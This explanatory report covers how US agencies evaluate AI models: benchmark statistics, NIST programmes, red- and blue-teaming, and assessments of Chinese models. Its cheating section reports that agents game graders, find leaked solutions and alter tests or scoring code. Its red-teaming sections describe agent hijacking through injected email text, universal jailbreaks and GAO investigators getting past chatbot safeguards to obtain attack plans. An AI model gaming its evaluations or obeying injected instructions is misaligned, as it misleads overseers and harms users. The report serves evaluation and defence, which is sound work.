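Suppose model A repairs 140 of the 200 faults (70%) and model B repairs 128 (64%), so A leads by 6 points. A different set of 200 faults would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically move. If each model had faced its own separate sample of *n* tasks, the formula would be

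$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of tasks that the models solve. With 0.70, 0.64 and 200 tasks, this comes to about 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, so it runs from about -3 to +15 points. Because zero lies inside the interval, the test does not separate the models. Nor does it show that they are equally good, as A could still be 15 points better.

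The agency can get more out of the same 200 faults if both models attempt all of them. Faults that both models repair, or that neither can repair, don't help to tell the models apart. What matters is how many faults only A repairs (*b*) and how many only B repairs (*c*). The standard error of the gap becomes

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Here are two ways in which the models could reach exactly the same scores:

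| | Models mostly succeed on the same faults | Models often succeed on different faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both repair it | 120 | 94 |
| Only A repairs it | 20 | 46 |
| Only B repairs it | 8 | 34 |
| Neither repairs it | 52 | 26 |
| 95% interval for A's lead | +1 to +11 points | -3 to +15 points |

In the left-hand column, the test favours A. Much of the uncertainty in the first calculation came from the luck of drawing easy or hard faults, which affects both models alike when they face the same faults. In the right-hand column, the models have different strengths, so giving them the same faults hardly reduces the uncertainty. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two totals alone, which is a good reason to publish results task by task.

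The agency could also add tasks. With four times as many faults, 800 separate ones for each model, and the same success rates, the interval would halve in width, to between about +1 and +11 points. About 470 faults would be just enough to exclude zero if the measured gap stayed at exactly 6 points, but the measured gap will vary. If A's true lead is 6 points, the agency would need about 960 faults per model for a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

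### What the score is supposed to stand for

Running the same test again may also change the result. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) explains that generative AI samples from probabilistic models, so a model may repair a fault on one attempt and fail on the next. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to spend money on more tasks or on more attempts at each task.

AI 800-3 helps with this decision by separating two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy as performance on the larger population of similar questions. The agency needs generalised accuracy because it cares about next year's faults. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from the models' own inconsistency, but not the uncertainty about whether the 200 old faults are typical. If the agency had a backlog of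 exactly those 200 faults and expected no more, it would need only benchmark accuracy, and repeated runs could reduce the uncertainty as far as it liked.

Evaluators often report one percentage without saying whether it is benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. The centre and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory compared the two using 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks. They found that the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark without having good evidence that its model is better at that kind of work.

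The report also recommends generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The method estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In NIST's tests it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it needs more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

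The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different things are hard for people and for models, or the writers judged the difficulty badly.

The method also shows how consistent a model is, which an average score does not. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the tables, the models tended to get the same result each time they tried a question, and results varied mainly from one question to another. On the fallacies, they more often succeeded on one attempt at a question and failed on another. A user could learn which table questions to avoid, but a model that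 answered a fallacy question correctly once might get it wrong the next time.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A formula cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. One common cause is leaked test data. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are public. A model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer may not know what is in its training data. In the invented example, if the agency had published its old repairs online, both models might score well on them and do much worse on new faults.

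AI agents can also go wrong by using their tools to find routes to a high score that the designers did not foresee. Hamin and Edelman, two of the centre's researchers, call it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. They divide cheating into solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that gives the solution away, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task properly.

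The centre looked for both in its records of past evaluations. It had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models to review them. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the centre gave each model a list of known problems for the benchmark, with examples of what counted and what did not, and a category for anything else.

Successful cheating turned up in about 0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and in 4.8% of runs on the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws. These rates are lower bounds. A rate of 0.3% would rarely change a comparison, but 4.8% easily could. If 4.8% of model A's 200 results had come from cheating, about 10 of its 140 repairs would not count, and its lead over model B, which did not cheat, would fall from 12 faults to about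 2. Reading the transcripts might reveal this problem, which better statistics would miss.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the instructions. They also want evaluators to agree on what an agent may use for each benchmark. A human programmer who looks up a known fix is doing the job well, so an agent that does the same has cheated only if the test was meant to measure whether it could find the fix alone. Evaluators with different rules could therefore honestly report different scores for the same model.

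The problem may grow as models become more capable, because they also get better at finding ways to score highly. According to NIST, agents that can write and run code have many new ways to find unintended solutions, and researchers at METR had already seen models alter tests or scoring code to raise their scores.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

Keeping the test secret is the most direct defence against leaked data. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from the centre. Defense One (2026) reported at the launch that the test data is not for training models.

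The programme has two kinds of participants. A data provider submits a private dataset and a task, such as recognising something in images, and learns how leading models perform on it. This role suits an organisation like the benefits agency, which knows its work well but may not know how to run a fair test. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Under the road map from NIST (2026), the programme would grow in four phases to hundreds of datasets and tasks.

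NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests for the first phase. In each one the model receives text and an image and replies in text:

| Test | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Average squared distance from the right value |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | A combined cost for missed events and false alarms |

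The tasks are scored differently because they involve different kinds of mistakes. An instrument setting can be slightly or badly wrong, so the score has to reflect the size of the error. A model could catch every fire in a set of public safety images by flagging every image, so the score there also has to count false alarms.

NIST publishes the results with the model's name and a measure of uncertainty, while the centre's agreements with frontier labs provide for sharing results confidentially. Publication makes the programme more useful to buyers, but a developer that expects a poor score may decide not to take part. NIST will protect the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not classified.

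The programme is still very small. At launch it had results from only one model, an open-source one from autumn 2025. NIST's *FAQs* say that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones, though some generalisation might become possible with many more datasets. Keeping the data secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but three tasks still cannot represent everything a model might do. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes, so they have to trust NIST to find them.

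### DualChem

DualChem, which appeared on 28 October 2026, also relies on private questions but covers a more dangerous subject, chemistry. It is the first benchmark from the centre's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing tools for AI. It came out about 20 months after they announced their research agreement in February 2025. The government chose to start with chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

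Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem has 600 realistic questions with both harmless and harmful uses, in areas such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The aim was to see how models handle such questions and how much the models could help a novice.

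Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score of 50% is about 4 points either way, so the best models do seem better than the typical one.

The findings on safeguards are more worrying. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was differed widely from the experts'. Models answered most questions even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said she was most surprised by the gap between identifying a risk and acting on it.

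The finding is that the models' refusals do not track the balance of risk and benefit, not that the models should have refused most of the questions. Chemists, teachers and students ask such questions for good reasons, and a model that refused them all would be safe but not very useful.

DualChem also does not measure "uplift", which is how much a model would help someone make a weapon beyond what they already know. A benchmark measures the model's answers, but a novice might misunderstand a correct answer, lack the equipment, or find the same information in a textbook. To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they got. Such studies are slower and more expensive than a benchmark, and for chemical weapons researchers would have to use harmless substitutes for the real task.

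NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), SP 2400-801, is the centre's draft on how to evaluate uplift. The centre published it on 24 November, and it is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

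## How do red-teaming and blue-teaming work in a government programme?

A benchmark like DualChem tests every model with the same questions, but an attacker who gets a refusal will reword the question and try again. Evaluators therefore have to attack a system's defences to find out how well they hold. The centre already does this with several developers.

### Attackers and reviewers

The definition of red-teaming in U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 doesn't require testers to explain why an attack worked or to suggest a fix. Blue-teamers must supply fixes and carry out "operational vulnerability evaluations", a phrase that suggests examining the system as people actually run it.

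Suppose a building-supplies company has an AI agent that reads incoming email, summarises it and files the invoices. A red team might pose as a customer and send an email containing text meant to make the agent forward a price list to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to an old problem in computer security: the agent receives its owner's instructions and outsiders' text as a single input, with no clear line between them.

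A blue team would start with the agent's permissions. An agent that only reads and files mail doesn't need to send anything to strangers, so the team might advise the company to remove that ability, or to have an employee approve every message to a new address. It might also advise blocking the agent's access to the payroll folder. Such changes limit the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list of the emails that fooled the agent mostly helps against those same emails.

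The two jobs overlap because a blue team has to attack the repaired agent to learn whether the repairs work. The developer's own security staff could do much of this work, but they would not count as a blue team under S. 3952 because they are not independent.

### An exercise from start to finish

Encode, an AI policy group, points out that red-teaming has no consistent standard. One company may give a varied group of experts full access, clear goals and unlimited time, while another gives a crowd of volunteers one short round of testing through the public interface. Both can truthfully say they red-teamed the product, which is why some researchers quoted by Encode think the practice "verges on security theater". A thorough exercise on the email agent would go roughly as follows.

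The company and the testers first agree what the testers may touch, who will see the results and whom to call if something breaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that access greatly affects what testers find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. It also gave them design documents and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

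Next they write a threat model, which describes the attacker's aims, knowledge and means. The attacker might be a stranger who can only send email, or an employee who knows how the agent works. The choice affects the result, because testers who know exactly which tools the agent has will succeed more often than most real strangers would.

The testers then need an environment where a successful attack hurts nobody, such as a copy of the mail system with invented customers. The centre ran its hijacking tests in AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking tools. The centre's staff spent several days fixing bugs in it and adding attacks that would do more serious harm, including running a program from an untrusted source and copying a user's files in bulk.

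Testers have to adapt their attacks to the system they are testing. The centre's tests, published in January 2025, used an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that resisted hijacking best at the time. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the centre and the British institute then used a random subset of the office tasks to develop new attacks, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. That model is now two years old, but a low success rate for known attacks may still only mean that the developer has already dealt with those attacks.

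Repeating attacks also matters, because a model can resist an attack once and fail the next time. In the centre's tests of five harmful actions, attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The 80% rate suggests that the agent resisted quite consistently in about a fifth of the cases, and that a single attempt understated the risk in many of the others.

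The testers rate each finding by its likely harm as well as its success rate. If one attack makes the email agent send a harmless note 60% of the time and another makes it leak the payroll 4% of the time, the 32% average describes neither problem, and the company should probably fix the leak first. The centre had the same problem with its own 57% average, which combined a harmless email with a theft of files followed by a ransom demand.

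Finally, the testers report privately to the developer, who makes repairs, and the testers try again. They should use variations as well as the original attack, since a filter may block one wording and miss another. They should also check that the agent still files invoices, because an agent that ignores all its mail would be very hard to hijack but could not do its job.

### What a government team adds

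Developers' own red teams know the product better and can more easily reach the engineers who can fix it. Anthropic credits the government teams with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, combined with knowledge of machine learning. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow work in classified settings, which is required for testing nuclear and some other weapons risks.

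A government team can also compare developers. After the largest competition the centre has taken part in, the organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The centre and its British counterpart received the whole dataset, so they can see whether a weakness comes from one company's mistake or is common across the industry. A company's own team would struggle to find this out.

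The centre's staff have no product to launch, so they lose nothing from a bad result. But they depend on the developer for access, and a company embarrassed by a team's findings could take longer to invite that team back.

### The agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

The centre signed its first memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that the centre planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST refused to release the memoranda,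 citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These also cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

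NIST reports that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to learn what a model could do for someone who got past its defences, and the ordinary version to learn how hard it is to get past them. A tester who has only the ordinary version can't easily tell whether a model gave a poor answer about toxins because it lacks the knowledge or because a safeguard worked. NIST's wording implies that developers don't always provide the version with weaker safeguards, and NIST does not say in the announcement who decides.

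The May announcement mentions no minimum time for testing, no duty to repair a flaw and no commitment to publish results. A month later, Executive Order 14409 created a separate arrangement with a window of up to 30 days for government access to the most capable models. The 2024 memoranda are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they had stricter terms.

Secrecy has a practical purpose, since publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it would help attackers. It is harder to justify after the fix. The public has seen only a few of the more than 40 evaluations.

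### Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed public accounts of the centre's red-teaming come from the two companies whose products it attacked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. The centre used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked it after its release in July 2025.

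The centre's team found two new security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. They later found that an attacker could combine the flaws with agent hijacking, and that the full attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

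Specialists in ordinary software security might have dismissed these flaws as harmless, and specialists in language models might never have found them, but the centre had both on one team. The team attacked the product after release, so customers were already using it with these flaws. Early access lets testers start sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find a serious problem before launch.

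The British institute's work with OpenAI on biological misuse is closer to blue-teaming. From May 2025, its staff repeatedly tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, which OpenAI strengthened after each round, with meetings about once a week. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors and switch off some protections to examine others separately. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, retrain its classifiers and correct how it enforced its rules.

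Anthropic had both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several kinds of weakness before and after release, including universal jailbreaks, and built an automated system that gradually improved its own attacks. Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses one at a time. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which is the sort of result a blue team should hope for.

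Both companies had good reason to present the work as a success, and Anthropic gave no success rates from before and after its repairs. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) adds little and mostly refers readers to the companies' accounts. But the companies admitted to real flaws, which makes their accounts more believable than a general assurance of safety.

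### Red-teaming competitions

A small expert team can study one product in depth, while a competition brings in hundreds of people with different ideas and puts many models under the same kind of attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The paper's co-authors included staff from the centre, the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

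The 464 participants tried to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, 15 involved programming agents, and 8 involved agents that use a screen and mouse. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

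In most scenarios, an attack had to cause the harm and stay hidden. One automatic check tested whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and another scored whether its final reply revealed the attack. Judging concealment by the final reply is realistic because few people read the long record of everything an agent did.

After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or about 3%. Participants succeeded against every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. A company choosing a model for its email agent therefore can't assume that a model that does well on general benchmarks is secure.

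Participants knew which harmful action they had to cause and could read the conversation before they attacked, which real attackers usually can't do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in real life. Attackers who can adapt over a longer exchange might do better, but the contest did not test that.

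The comparison between models is also imperfect. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The gap between the best and worst models looks too large to be due to chance, but a difference of half a point between models ranked next to each other probably means little.

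The findings on transfer may be more useful to a government tester than the ranking. Some families of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several companies' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team with little time could therefore develop its attacks on the most robust model and reuse them on the others. This also suggests that the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions, so one developer's fix could be worth sharing with the others.

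An earlier, larger contest had similar results. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, tested 22 agents in 44 scenarios and collected 1.8 million attacks. They found hardly any relation between an agent's robustness and its capability, size or computing budget. They then used the data to build a benchmark that achieved a success rate of nearly 100% against every agent they tested. The 3% in the later contest is consistent with this because it included every clumsy first try. A real attacker can skip those and start with whatever worked for somebody else.

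### GAO's test of four chatbots

Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) worked covertly from the position of an ordinary user with bad intentions, without the special access that developers give the centre. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to study the misuse of chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

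In April 2026 the investigators tested each chatbot once on a randomly assigned scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four chatbots produced plans that GAO considered feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, including by refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

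One run per chatbot can't show which is safest, and GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. The result is still strong evidence that the safeguards stop fewer than nine in ten such efforts. If they stopped nine in ten, the chance of all four getting through would be 1 in 10,000.

How much the chatbots helped is less certain. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but argues that the chatbots turned it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. Testing that claim of uplift would require a comparison group.

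GAO's exercise was red-teaming with very little blue-teaming. GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked, but did not work with them on repairs. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards. A second round with the same scenarios would measure how much they had improved.

### What a failed attack proves

In all these exercises, a flaw may exist even when testers fail to find one. If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that limit assumes that real attackers use the same kinds of attack as the testers, and the jump from 11% to 81% in the centre's hijacking tests shows how badly wrong this assumption can be.

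A low success rate may not protect a system that attackers can try again and again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The first two rates below are the highest and lowest from the Gray Swan contest. The third is the rate that would result if a repair cut the lowest rate to a tenth of its value.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
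|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker gains little by repeating an attack that a model consistently resists, but an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the table suggests. In the Gray Swan contest, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

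The table also supports the best reply to the objection, which is that cutting the success rate to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding. Locks and bank vaults are useful for the same reason, even though a skilled burglar with enough time can open any of them.

Extra attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack. Suppose an attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and, if it fails, a 2% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has only about a one-in-five chance of succeeding before being banned. OpenAI reports some evidence for this effect. Towards the end of the British institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The testers could carry on only because OpenAI had switched off its system for banning accounts.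 The British institute agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

GAO's test weakens that reply. Its investigators ran into safeguards, including account suspensions, and still finished their plans. A ban hinders an attacker much less if they can simply open another account. The two cases differ, though, since GAO needed one plan for a conventional attack, while the British testers wanted a method that would work on almost any biological question, against what may be stronger defences.

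The reply is weakest for models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can run such a model on a private computer, where the developer can't ban accounts or count failed attempts. The developer can fix the next version but can't recall copies of the old one.

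## What have the centre's published model assessments found?

The centre keeps most of its work on American models confidential, but between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five assessments of Chinese models. Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, so the centre can test the models without an agreement with the developer. The 2025 results are now out of date. In the newest full assessment, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed as well as an American model released six months earlier.

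### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first assessment came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model won on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

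The differences in security were much larger. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on US frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, agents that did so sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

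Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, one American model matched its best model on 13 benchmarks at an average of 35% lower cost. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. iHLS reports that the centre also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

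In December CAISI published a shorter assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, and judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. Both Chinese models solved 40% of Cybench, a set of security puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 74%. Kimi was competitive in mathematics, and beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one of the two contests.

The centre also asked Kimi political questions in four languages. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship. The centre had expanded its list of questions since September, so readers can't compare these scores with the earlier ones. None of the three 2026 assessments reports on political content.

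### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different benchmarks. V4 did well on those DeepSeek had chosen, but solved only 46% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, against 63% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The centre had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

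The cost finding was the opposite of the one in 2025. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more across the seven.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the centre published its assessment a month later. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models.

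| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21 | Not tested | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Repairing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
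| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 98 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

The science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate these models. PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, still separates them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the centre found that on PortBench it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

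GLM-5.2 did far better on security than DeepSeek had in 2025. The centre tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none worked. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one kind of attack.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when the centre gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on how malicious a request sounds than on what the model is doing. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. The biology test scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one.

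The last of the five, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is dated 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in the centre's own report, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone.

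These findings are already becoming outdated. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By then the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its assessments.

### How benchmark scores become "months behind"

The centre combines its scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Like the method in AI 800-3, it estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

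$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. For the V4 assessment, the results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to take every test, because the method accounts for the difficulty of the ones it took.

The centre reports ability in points, similar to chess ratings. A model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

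The centre converts score gaps into months by finding the date when American models reached the same level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was six months behind overall. In cyber skills alone, it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind.

Random error in the ratings matters little here. V4's rating had a margin of error of 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months after GPT-5, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress at that rate.

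The formula's assumptions matter more. It gives each model a single ability, so a model with a higher rating should do better on every kind of task. Opus 4.6 is rated well above V4, yet V4 was slightly ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks. The "eight months behind" estimate is an average over some skills where V4 had caught up and others where it was much further behind.

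That average also depends on the mix of tests. In May the centre gave equal weight to five areas, including abstract reasoning, where V4 did badly. The GLM-5.2 assessment no longer included ARC-AGI-2, so the change of tests may explain some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted the May chart as showing a steadily widening gap. Two months later the centre found a shorter lag using a different set of tests, so its results don't strongly support either a widening or a closing gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to the Chinese summary in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Both of the centre's figures fall within that range.

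Finally, the method measures the time between public releases. A company may hold back a finished model for months, so a lag in releases can differ from a lag in research. When frontier models improve faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Comparing a model with the best American one helps the centre judge competition between countries, which is part of its job, but many buyers need a different comparison. A hospital that has to keep patients' records on its own computers can't send them to GPT-5, so in 2025 its realistic American option was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published. The scores that the centre published that December were much closer for these two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss, than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek V3.1 won by 55% to 43% on repairing software and lost by 40% to 50%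 on Cybench. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and other investigators in Congress concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance buyers want.

The choice of model affects the cost results even more, because the centre compared prices with only one American model each time. For V4, it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text by which companies charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is sensible, since buyers care more about the work a model does than about its size. But the centre counted only the cost of tasks that both models solved, and customers also pay for failed attempts.

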